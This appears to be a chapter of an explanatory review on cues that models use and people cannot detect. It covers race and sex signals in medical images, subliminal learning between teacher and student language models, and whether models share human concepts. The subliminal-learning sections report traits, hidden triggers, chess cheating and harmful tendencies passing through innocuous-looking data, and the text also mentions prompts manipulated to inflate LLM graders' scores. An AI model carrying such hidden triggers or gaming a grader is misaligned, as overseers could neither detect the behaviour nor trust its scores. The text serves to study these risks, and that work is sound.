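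The byte model was right 99.9% of the time on the spelling tasks in *CUTE*, but its overall score was 54.1%. Direct access to letters almost eliminated spelling errors, but the model still made many errors in tasks such as inserting or swapping characters. This fits the results with spelling bee embeddings and is some of the best evidence that lacking access to letters and manipulating them poorly are separate problems.

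H-Net, from Hwang, Wang and Gu's *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), learns where to divide the text as part of its main training, without a separate model to measure uncertainty. It compares the encoder's output at neighbouring bytes and computes

p = ½ · (1 − cosine similarity)

A new chunk starts where p is at least 0.5. If two neighbouring outputs have a similarity of 0.8, p is 0.1 and the chunk continues, while a similarity of −0.2 gives a p of 0.6 and starts a new chunk. Repeating the process builds larger chunks out of smaller ones. With two such stages, H-Net matched a token-based transformer about twice its size. It was also less affected by changes such as random capital letters, and its advantage was greater for Chinese, computer code and DNA, where ordinary tokenizers work less well.

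Both designs are more complicated to train than a model with a tokenizer. They can also be slower than such a model for the same number of arithmetic operations, because existing software and chips are better suited to regular chunks. Hwang and colleagues reported that their implementation could take up to twice as long to train as an ordinary model, and their largest models had fewer than 2 billion parameters. Rabe and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that models which learn their own chunks may eventually make tokenizers unnecessary, but their complexity makes them risky for large training runs.

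## Signals that models use and people cannot detect

A network can get an answer right, or change its behaviour, because of something in its data that people can't see. People are less likely to notice this than a chat model miscounting the letters in a word. Researchers have found it happening with medical images and with text from other models, none of which was designed to fool the network. In each case, it matters whether the signal is in the data itself or only in the relation between two models, whether people could learn to detect it, and whether it changes anything important.

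### Race from X-rays

Most radiologists believe it is almost impossible to tell a patient's race from a medical image. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained ordinary CNNs to do this using three collections of chest X-rays from about 209,000 patients. The labels were the patients' self-reported race, which the study treats as a social category rather than a biological one.

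The score is the AUC. For the label "Black", it is the probability that the network assigns that label a higher value for a randomly chosen Black patient than for a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from the collection used in training | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Chest X-rays from a different collection | 0.91 to 0.98 |
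| Chest CT scans from the collection used in training | 0.96 |
| Chest CT scans from different collections | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |

A network that had learned only features specific to one hospital's images, like the pneumonia detector that used a metal token, should have failed on the other collections. The networks also did well when all the images came from one hospital or one type of machine.

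Gichoya and colleagues then tested characteristics that might reveal race. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and build reached only 0.65. The image networks still scored 0.94 or higher when the researchers clipped the brightest parts of the X-rays, which mostly show bone. A network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases scored only 0.75, which fits less well with the other results, and the main text of the paper doesn't discuss the drop.

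The researchers also could not locate the cue by filtering or cropping the images. Networks trained on blurred X-rays did well until the blur was severe. Networks trained on fine detail alone did well even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. Scores stayed above chance even when the images were shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels, which can show hardly any anatomy. When the researchers divided the X-rays into a 3 × 3 grid, removing any one piece made little difference, and in most cases a single piece gave almost the same score as the whole image.

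These tests rule out a single cue in one place or at one level of detail, but not several cues that are each nearly sufficient, because removing one would leave the others.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* later reported that networks could predict age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but not race. Their limited success with race seemed to come from predicting other characteristics that differed between racial groups. This may not explain the X-ray results, since the known characteristics that Gichoya and colleagues tested predicted race poorly. The X-rays could still contain a similar indirect cue that nobody had recorded.

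The signal carries over between hospitals and between networks of different designs, so it is in the images. We don't know whether people could learn to see it. Gichoya and colleagues didn't test radiologists, so the claim that radiologists can't see the signal is based on professional opinion, and there is no known cue to teach them.

Earlier studies had found that networks reading chest X-rays were more likely to wrongly label Black and female patients as healthy than White and male patients. A network that can recognise race could be using it in its diagnoses, but the 2022 experiments did not test whether diagnostic networks do so. They do suggest that information about race would be very difficult to remove from the images, so Gichoya and colleagues recommend checking each model's performance on each group separately.

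### Sex from photographs of the retina

Doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. In 2018 Poplin and colleagues reported that a network could tell a patient's sex from these photographs with an AUC of 0.97. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that nobody had yet replicated the result.

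Later studies confirmed the effect but mostly found it weaker. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* reports an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5% for a model trained on 84,743 photographs. Accuracy fell to 78.6% on 252 photographs from an eye clinic. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.80 from photographs and 0.90 from three-dimensional scans in a mixed group of patients.

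*AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites tests in which ophthalmologists did no better than chance at telling a person's sex from retinal photographs. But researchers have identified part of the cue. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work in which a simple statistical model predicted the sex of young adults from measurements of the photographs, with an AUC of 0.78. Women's retinas were slightly greener and bluer, the disc where the optic nerve leaves the eye was more oval, and one artery ran closer to the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. The fovea seems to matter to networks too, since accuracy in the test on clinic photographs was 85.4% for healthy eyes and 69.4% for eyes with disease at the fovea.

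People could presumably learn to look for these differences, or at least measure them. A patient's sex is usually in the medical record, so predicting it is mainly useful as a sign that men's and women's eyes differ in ways doctors had overlooked. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns* uses a network to look for such differences in diabetic eye disease.

### Fragile patterns that help with diagnosis

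Mouton and colleagues measured how much medical classifiers gain from non-robust features, which predict the label but can be reversed by a small perturbation. In their random-target relabelling experiment, networks trained on the relabelled images scored 59.2% on microscope images of tissue, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on detecting pneumonia in X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. Robust features that leaked into the training images may have raised these scores, as they did for CIFAR-10.

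They then compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which discourages non-robust features. The test pictures were either unaltered or degraded, for example by blur, noise or compression. The table gives the average of the accuracies for each class.

| Training and test pictures | Tissue images | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, unaltered pictures | 88.6% | 82.9% |
| Adversarial training, unaltered pictures | 76.1% | 72.6% |
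| Ordinary training, degraded pictures | 24.9% | 27.7% |
| Adversarial training, degraded pictures | 45.8% | 60.9% |

Ordinary training did better than adversarial training by 10 to 12 percentage points on unaltered pictures, which would matter a great deal in a diagnosis. It did worse by 21 to 33 points on degraded pictures. Adversarial training helped with degraded pictures in all of the five collections except the pneumonia X-rays.

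The fragile patterns are real features of the data, since they help with new pictures from the same source. But a hospital that changed its scanner or its file compression might lose the benefit and end up worse off. The pictures in the experiment were only 32 × 32 pixels, and the networks had not been trained to cope with the degradation, so the size of the effect in a clinic could be quite different. Mouton and colleagues describe the patterns as impossible for people to interpret, but they did not ask specialists to try.

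### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues described a hidden signal in text, which they called subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment as follows:

1. They gave a language model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, which told it to love a certain animal, such as owls. This model is the teacher.
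2. They asked the teacher to continue short lists of numbers, such as "796, 689, 494".
3. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They trained a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never received the instructions about the animal.
5. They asked the student to name its favourite animal.

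The control was another student, trained on numbers that the same model produced without the special instructions. The original study also used computer code and written-out reasoning in place of numbers, and harmful behaviour in place of a favourite animal.

The effect can be large. In a version with politicians, the control student based on the open model Qwen2.5-7B mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, compared with about 78% for the student whose teacher had been told to favour Trump.

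The strength of subliminal learning also varies with the trait, the model and the type of data. When the teacher's preferred animal was the dog, elephant or tiger, the Qwen student became less likely to name it. Ministral 8B, another open model, showed almost no effect with any trait. Lists of chess moves transmitted preferences less strongly than lists of numbers. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* tested a tendency to choose a particular letter in multiple-choice questions. Students picked it up in seven of eight models, but the shift ranged from less than 0.2 percentage points to about 10. A student can also pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026).

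### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that a preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, and they proved a theorem that suggests why. A simplified version for squared error shows the idea. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ. For any input, let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce this difference, its weights change by

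α JᵀJΔ

where α is the step length. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

Δ · (α JᵀJΔ) = α ‖JΔ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change. This holds for any input, so the training text doesn't have to mention owls. If the student started from different weights, it would have a different J and the overlap could be negative. The argument covers only small steps and doesn't predict how much of the trait will pass to the student.

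The theorem shows that a shared start is enough to pull the student in the teacher's direction, but not that it is necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether it is necessary. They trained many students on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, and counted how many became more likely to name that animal than every control student. The last column gives the typical gain among those students, in percentage points.

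| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred in every row more often than chance would explain, so a shared starting point isn't necessary, though it makes the effect much stronger. The first four rows are for small models with 160 million parameters. The strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also made the student worse at ordinary text.

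Tang and colleagues also found part of the signal in the numbers themselves. They counted how often the teacher began its answers with each number, then generated new lists at random with the same frequencies. These lists produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Earlier studies found that shuffling the numbers across answers removed most of the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma, so order and context seem to matter more in those models.

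A person could count the numbers but could not tell from the counts alone that the teacher loved owls. The student can turn the data's trace of the teacher into the same preference only if the two models have similar internal connections. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that these connections are mostly accidental. They added the same random noise to the weights of the teacher and student, which should weaken meaningful links between animals and numbers but create new accidental ones that both models share. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. Tang and colleagues found some transfer between unrelated models, so at least a few of the connections must be common to different models.

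*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teacher's instructions shift its internal activity in a particular direction, and that training on its numbers shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction. Reversing this shift in the student removed more than half of the preference it had acquired. The explanation also accounts for some cases in which the preference did not transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the shift directly to the original model did not make it prefer the animal, and neither did training it on the teacher's numbers.

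### Is the effect an artefact of the training method?

Most of these experiments use LoRA, a training method that saves compute by leaving a model's weights unchanged and learning a small addition to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect was strongest for additions of medium size and disappeared when all the weights were trained. The effect also depended on the system prompt. A student with a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% when tested without one. Before training, the rate was 8.9%.

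Feng (2026) replied in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* that Nief and colleagues had used the same step length for every size of addition. When Feng used more data and a suitable step length for each size, the trait passed at every size. It also passed when Feng trained all the weights, but that required hundreds of thousands of examples. Showing the student 10,000 examples forty times worked less well than showing it 25,800 different examples twice. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer in a small model when they trained all its weights. The effect is therefore not specific to LoRA, but Feng's result doesn't change its dependence on the system prompt, so a tester who used the wrong prompt could miss a trait.

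### Skills, triggers and cheating

Behaviour more consequential than a harmless fondness for owls can pass from teacher to student models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained students on filtered data from teachers with three other kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour of the teacher | What the student's data contained | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
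| Counts letters accurately | Answers to unrelated requests | 44.1% correct | 26.6% for a control student |
| Answers in French if the prompt includes a female name | Numbers | French in 23.5% of such cases | 0.0% with male names |
| Cheats at chess against a computer | Numbers | Tried to cheat in 58.3% of games | At most 7.3% for control students |

The second result is perhaps the most surprising, because the student learned both a behaviour and its trigger from data with no names and no French. In the main French experiment and the chess experiment, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the text alone. A student also learned the French behaviour from text alone, but it needed 50 times as much data. When Dubiński and colleagues used a Qwen teacher to train a student from a different model family, Nemotron, the student's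 letter counting did not improve.

Filtering the training text can't solve the problem if the student writes that text. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) had students answer harmless prompts, while a teacher that gave harmful advice supplied only the probability it assigned to each token in their answers. The students still became more likely to give harmful answers, and the effect was stronger than when students trained on the teacher's own text. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that traits can also pass through the scores that a judge model gives to a student's answers, although they did so in only some of the combinations tested.

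Developers often train one model on the output of another, so unwanted behaviour could realistically spread in these ways. But the experimenters deliberately gave their teacher models a strong trait and usually took all the data from a single teacher. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that most demonstrations use tens of thousands of examples. Nobody knows how often the effect occurs by accident in commercial training.

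### Finding the trait in the data

Reading the numbers is unlikely to reveal the trait. Hadley and Gultepe report that when Cloud and colleagues asked language models to inspect the data, the models failed to identify it. In the replication by van der Weijden and colleagues, a simple classifier trained to separate the numbers of a teacher model that favoured pandas from ordinary ones had an AUC of only 0.53. People might notice a difference in frequencies if they could compare both sets, but these results don't suggest that practice would let them recognise the preference for pandas.

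Methods that use a model to examine the data are more promising. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a program that searches for a written instruction to explain the data. The program found instructions that reflected the hidden trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that identified hidden traits and stopped them from passing to the student, without making the student worse at its intended task.

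## Whether different cues imply non-human concepts

A network that reads race from an X-ray is using a signal that no person has found. Cases like this feed a broader argument about whether models share people's concepts at all, which has four steps:

1. Models often reach the same answers as people by using different cues.
2. Some of the features they use match no human concept.
3. In unfamiliar situations, those features and the human concept lead to different answers.
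4. A model that seems to share a concept such as "harm" or "honest" may therefore be tracking something else.

Here, a model shares a concept with people if it sorts cases the way they do, including cases unlike any in its training data.

Different writers have argued for different steps. Geirhos and colleagues argued that human-like performance doesn't imply a human-like method, and Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks use predictive patterns people don't. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a forum post, calls the apparent success of image recognition a façade, because networks can respond very differently to pictures that look ordinary to people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), argued in 2022 that an AI's thoughts would not be built from the concepts people use. Salvatore and colleagues come closest to arguing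 for the last step. They call adversarial examples a "prototypical warmup problem of misalignment", and warn that making AI follow human values across all possible texts and pictures may be even harder than making image recognition robust.

There is strong evidence that neural networks and people use different cues, but it doesn't establish that they have different concepts. A doctor who listens to a patient's chest and one who looks at an X-ray use different cues, and both can have the same concept of pneumonia.

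### When a failure reveals a missing ability

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies a distinction from linguistics and psychology to neural networks. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They seem to know that unsupported objects fall but lack the hand control to show it. Other failures reflect a lack of competence. Chimpanzees don't have the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one with American Sign Language. It learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

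Firestone argues that some differences between people and networks also disappear in a fairer test. In one experiment, people could recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy dropped sharply once the patch shrank below a certain size. CNNs' accuracy on the same patches declined gradually. The experimenters concluded that people rely on discrete parts of an object and CNNs don't, but they had selected the patches for people. When another team selected patches for the CNNs, the CNNs' accuracy dropped just as sharply. Firestone interprets the texture bias in a similar way, because CNNs learned to rely on shape once their training pictures required it.

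One difference between CNNs and people seemed to remain under fair testing. Nine CNNs could learn whether one shape enclosed another, but were near chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. Some researchers attributed this to the networks' lack of feedback connections. Funke, Borowski and colleagues then reported in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021) that feedback might not be necessary for such visual reasoning tasks. The failure may therefore reveal more about those nine networks than about feed-forward networks in general.

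The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that researchers often score machines against an inflated idea of what people can do, a bias Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". The tests with cue-conflict pictures may be an example, because people often disagreed about the textures even when asked to name them.

Firestone's distinction is more useful when a network fails at something people can do than when it succeeds by using something people can't detect. Firestone points out that some perturbations are too small to show up on an ordinary screen, so we can't learn anything about the mind from a person's failure to respond to them. That matters for psychology, but it makes little difference to someone who has to check a model's decisions. They can't see what the model responded to, whether the limit is in the screen, the eye or the mind.

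### Evidence that models converge

If any capable system comes to represent the world in much the same way, models are less likely to have alien concepts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different designs, tasks and types of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real things. The hypothesis treats pictures and sentences as the shadows, and holds that models trained on either one recover the same reality behind them.

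To compare two models, they find the k nearest neighbours of each item according to each model's embeddings, and count how many neighbours the two lists share:

score = average over items i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

N_A(i) is the set of the k items closest to item i in model A, and N_B(i) is the same for model B. If k is 10 and the two sets share two items, item i scores 2/10, or 0.2. The models can have embeddings of different lengths, because the score depends only on which items are close together. When one model takes pictures and the other takes text, each item is a picture paired with its caption.

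Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models and found that those that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another. Language models that were better at predicting text also shared more neighbours with image models. But the highest score between a language model and an image model was only 0.16, meaning they shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

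They also have a mathematical argument for convergence. Some training methods give two items similar embeddings if they occur together more often than chance would predict. With ideal training, the similarity of items a and b is

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that both occur close together in time. If every event produces exactly one picture and one caption, two pictures occur together exactly as often as their captions do. The image model and the text model then arrive at the same similarities. Colours offer a real example. Huh and colleagues recovered roughly the same arrangement of colours from photographs and from text, and it resembled the arrangement that people perceive.

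Real pictures and captions don't match one to one. A caption leaves out most of a picture, and no picture expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech" as directly as the sentence does. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that systems built for a narrow purpose may use shortcuts that have little to do with reality. They also say researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

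### Criticisms of the convergence results

Some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two causes. Longer embeddings look more alike by chance when there are few items to compare. Some models in the study had embeddings of about 8,000 numbers for only 1,024 pictures. A search for the best-matching pair of layers is also more likely to find a chance match in deeper models, because they have more layers.

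To correct for both, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right pictures, repeated the whole analysis many times, and found the score τ that shuffled data rarely exceeded. The corrected score is

(observed score − τ) / (highest possible score − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below τ. The table gives the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to image models. The first two measures compare the overall geometry of the embeddings.

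| Measure of similarity | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are close together, but not on how far apart items are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that this contrast is harder to interpret because the measures behind it differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

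Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. With only 1,024 pictures, a photograph of a car may have few other cars to choose from, so both models pick the same ones. With millions, the image model can find a car in the same pose, and the text model can find a caption about the same make. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by enlarging the collection:

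| Pictures with captions | Shared neighbours, k = 10 | Shared neighbours, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so having more items doesn't fully explain the drop. Agreement between text and images also stayed stable when k was scaled to 1% of the collection's size. Image and language models seem to agree on broad categories but to arrange the items within them differently. Longer captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that, among recent ones, higher scores on reasoning tests no longer came with greater similarity to image models.

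There are also theoretical doubts about whether networks converge on a shared representation. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) proves that simplified linear networks can converge perfectly, but also states that most of the solutions with the lowest error don't share a representation. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't guarantee convergence, and something about training has to favour the shared solution. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers still don't agree on what the models are supposed to be converging to.

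These studies compare models with other models, so none of them directly measures whether models share human concepts. Networks can converge on features people don't use, such as non-robust features. Pairs of similar image models could therefore score well for reasons unrelated to human concepts.

### Natural abstractions

In posts from the early 2020s, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that most details of a system don't matter to anything far away from it. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but predicting how it will push on a piston takes little more than its temperature, pressure and volume. Wentworth calls such summaries natural abstractions. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same summaries, and that these include most everyday human concepts, such as "tree".

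If that is right, a capable model should have a concept of a tree even if no one taught it the word, because trees are a useful way to divide up the world. Non-robust features count against the strongest version of this claim. Networks learn faint patterns that disappear when someone compresses the file, and such patterns are hardly summaries that matter far away. The hypothesis could still be true in a weaker form, in which models learn the natural abstractions along with many fragile patterns.

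The hypothesis is also more convincing for trees than for honesty or harm. Whether a statement is honest depends on what the speaker believes and intends, and whether an action is harmful depends partly on what people value. A system could predict the physical world well without either concept, but learning them would help more if it had to predict what people write and do.

### Which picture is the odd one out?

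Psychologists measure people's sense of similarity by showing them three pictures and asking which is the odd one out. To test a model the same way, the experimenter finds the two pictures with the most similar embeddings and counts the third as the model's answer. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, collected human answers for three kinds of choice and compared them with those of several image models. They then trained the models further on human-like judgments. The table gives agreement with the answer most people chose, for which guessing would score 33%.

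| Three pictures from | Typical agreement among people | Models before training | Models after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different categories | 61.9% | 36.1% to 57.4% | 65.7% to 68.6% |
| The same category | 65.9% | 46.0% to 62.9% | 58.9% to 62.9% |
| Two classes, with one picture from the second | 89.2% | 70.4% to 93.7% | up to 93.2% |

Many of the models were good at picking out a picture from a different class. They did worst when the pictures showed very different things, which people compare using broad distinctions such as living and non-living. One vision transformer placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After the extra training, it placed lizards with other animals. In the first row, the trained models scored above the typical agreement among people because they predicted the majority's choice better than one person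 usually does.

To produce judgments for training the other models, Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted one large model with little more than a linear transformation, which can stretch, shrink and combine the numbers in an embedding but can't add information about the picture. The adjusted model matched people's choices in 61.7% of cases on an existing set of similarity judgments, close to the estimated maximum of 66.7%. Most of the information behind people's choices must therefore have already been in the original model's embeddings, but with too little weight.

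This is good evidence that image models don't entirely lack broad human categories, but it doesn't show that they would use those categories without the extra training. The existing set of judgments also favours broad categories. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) explains that the experimenters picked the set's pictures at random, so people mostly distinguished between animals, tools and food rather than between fine details.

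The extra training also made the models' uncertainty more human-like. With very different pictures, it raised the correlation between the models' uncertainty and the time people took to answer from almost zero to about 0.5. Accuracy after seeing one labelled example per class rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. Two chat models from 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as, or slightly better than, the better image models that lacked the extra training, so learning from text had not yet closed the gap with people.

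These results do not necessarily contradict the finding by Koepke and colleagues that models agree on broad structure and differ on detail. Koepke and colleagues compared image models with language models, while Muttenthaler and colleagues compared image models with people. The two studies also divide the levels differently. Koepke and colleagues count knowing that a photograph shows a dog as broad structure, while the broad level in Muttenthaler and colleagues' study concerns what dogs have in common with fish.

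### How similar embeddings can respond differently

A model can match human similarity judgments on ordinary photographs and still change its answer when someone alters a few pixel values. Similarity scores are averages over ordinary pictures, while an attack looks for a change that ordinary pictures almost never contain. Suppose two models each give a picture a single number:

A = s

B = s + 10t

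Here s is a large-scale property that varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 1. The faint pattern t varies independently with a standard deviation of only 0.01. On ordinary pictures, 10t therefore contributes a standard deviation of 0.1, and the correlation between A and B is

1 / √(1 + 0.1²) ≈ 0.995

The two models seem almost identical on ordinary photographs, so comparing them there would reveal little about how differently they respond to an attack. Because t may be the sum of tiny changes to thousands of pixels, an attacker might be able to raise it by 0.3 without visibly changing the picture. That would raise B by 3, enough to move a typical picture to the far end of the scale, and leave A unchanged.

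Experiments with people also suggest that a network can resemble people at one level of processing and differ at another, which a single score for the whole model can hide. *MAME*, a study that used people's responses to search for image changes they can't notice, found that people and networks were well aligned on high-level features but not in low-level processing. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that CNNs matched people's judgments best in their final layer, while transformers trained on pictures with text matched best in their middle layers.

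Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the disjunction problem. Suppose some activity in a network occurs whenever it receives a picture of a cat, but also for certain images that look like noise. The activity could stand for "cat", with occasional mistakes, or for "cat or noise of this kind". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations between embeddings can't solve this problem, and that researchers need to look at how a system uses a representation in its tasks. The problem is also practical, because networks confidently accept huge sets of noise images.

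### Artefacts and illusions

Patterns that match no human concept may still be useful. Buckner argues that the debate over non-robust features in adversarial examples has overlooked the possibility that some are artefacts, which fall between real patterns and random noise. Artefacts are regular patterns that an instrument creates while measuring the world. A lens flare, for example, isn't an object in the scene, but it appears wherever bright light hits the lens at certain angles. Similarly, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn hasn't changed. Once people understood this effect, they could use it in weather radar, which measures the speed of rain from the change in frequency of the returning radio echo.

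Buckner concludes that scientists should neither discard nor trust the features before understanding where they come from. Modelling how proteins fold may depend on complicated patterns that no person can grasp, and a network that detects them could be more useful than one limited to human concepts. But a feature that is an artefact could mislead scientists as soon as the instrument changes. Mouton and colleagues' medical classifiers, which did badly on degraded images, fit this description.

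Buckner connects the problem to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain date or blue after it. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both descriptions equally well, but they predict different colours after it. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped people to notice properties like green because tracking them helped their ancestors survive. A network has no such ancestry, so its training data and design have to favour properties like green over ones like grue, and the parcel depot's stickers show how easily the data can fail to do so.

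People also make systematic mistakes about pictures. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, yet people who see the illusion still have the concept of length. Similarly, a network that labels a perturbed image of a cat "dog" could still have a concept of cats. This weakens any argument that infers a missing concept from a strange mistake alone.

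People see illusions too, but that doesn't remove the concern about how models handle unfamiliar situations. Someone who suspects that two lines only look different in length can measure them with a ruler, whereas an ordinary image classifier has no second method to check its answer. People also mostly share their illusions, so they can warn each other and design around them. A model's mistakes are a problem for its users mainly because they occur where people don't expect them.

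### From image labels to goals

Image classifiers are imperfect evidence about how language models learn concepts such as "harm". A CIFAR-10 network learns ten labels, and its training doesn't reward it for understanding anything else about cats. A language model learns from a huge amount of text in which people accuse, excuse, praise and argue about difficult cases. Huh and colleagues reason that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so a simple shortcut for "honest" is less likely to survive a language model's training than a shortcut for "cat" is to survive an image classifier's.

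However, a network can have a concept without relying on it. AlexNet contained information about shape that had little influence on its answers. Similarly, a language model could predict very well what people would call harmful while something else guided its behaviour. Showing that it can define "harm" or label examples correctly would not rule this out.

Adversarial examples also have to be searched for, and most users aren't attackers. But a system can run a similar search itself if it considers many plans and picks the one with the highest score. Suppose a plan's harmlessness score is the sum of its true harmlessness and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among 10,000 plans, the highest score will average about 5.4, and half of that will be error. The more plans the system considers, the larger the expected error in its choice. This is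 the most direct way the trouble with image labels could carry over to goals, though it depends on how extensively the system searches and how large its errors can get.

Some evidence suggests that language models have the same kind of weakness. Salvatore and colleagues expect that for any next token, a huge number of gibberish sequences would make a model predict it confidently. They cite Yamamura and Ganguli, who in 2024 manipulated prompts to make language models grading answers give higher grades. Those grades no longer tracked quality as people understand it. The example concerns deliberate attacks on older models, so it doesn't show how often a current model would misjudge ordinary but unfamiliar cases.

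Separating the concept from its usual cues, as with the stickers, would give better evidence. The table compares a model that refuses harmful requests with one that refuses requests containing alarming words.

| Request | If the model tracks harm | If the model tracks alarming words |
|---|---|---|
| How do I poison my neighbour's dog? | Refuses | Refuses |
| How do I bake bread? | Answers | Answers |
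| How do I kill a frozen program? | Answers | Refuses |
| How do I get my aunt to sign a new will without reading it? | Refuses | Answers |

Passing this test would rule out one crude alternative, but a subtler one could remain. Combining several methods would give stronger evidence. Researchers could find the internal activity that seems to represent harm, change it, and see whether the model's decisions change as predicted, including in other languages and in long tasks. They could also have a program search for texts that the model rates as honest and ask people whether they agree. Any such study needs a human baseline, because people agreed with one another only about 60% of the time on some odd-one-out questions and may disagree as much about difficult cases of harm.

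The four-step argument would be stronger if models of similar ability regularly disagreed with people about cases on which people agree, and if those disagreements followed a consistent pattern that matched no human distinction. Subliminal learning is only indirect evidence, because the trait that spreads can be as ordinary as a preference for owls.

### Features without a human name

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour through its internal features. They often look at the inputs that most activate each feature in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, then give it a name such as "dog's ear" or "legal text". If some features match no human concept, naming them this way can go wrong in two ways.

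The researchers may leave such a feature out of their explanation. In the earlier example of a classifier for cats and dogs, a faint pattern contributed half of a typical cat's score. An explanation that mentioned only the visible large-scale property would seem reasonable and would often predict the right answer, but it would miss the pattern that an attacker could use to reverse that answer. Similarly, an explanation of a diagnostic network that listed only the signs radiologists know would be incomplete if the network also used the unidentified signal for race.

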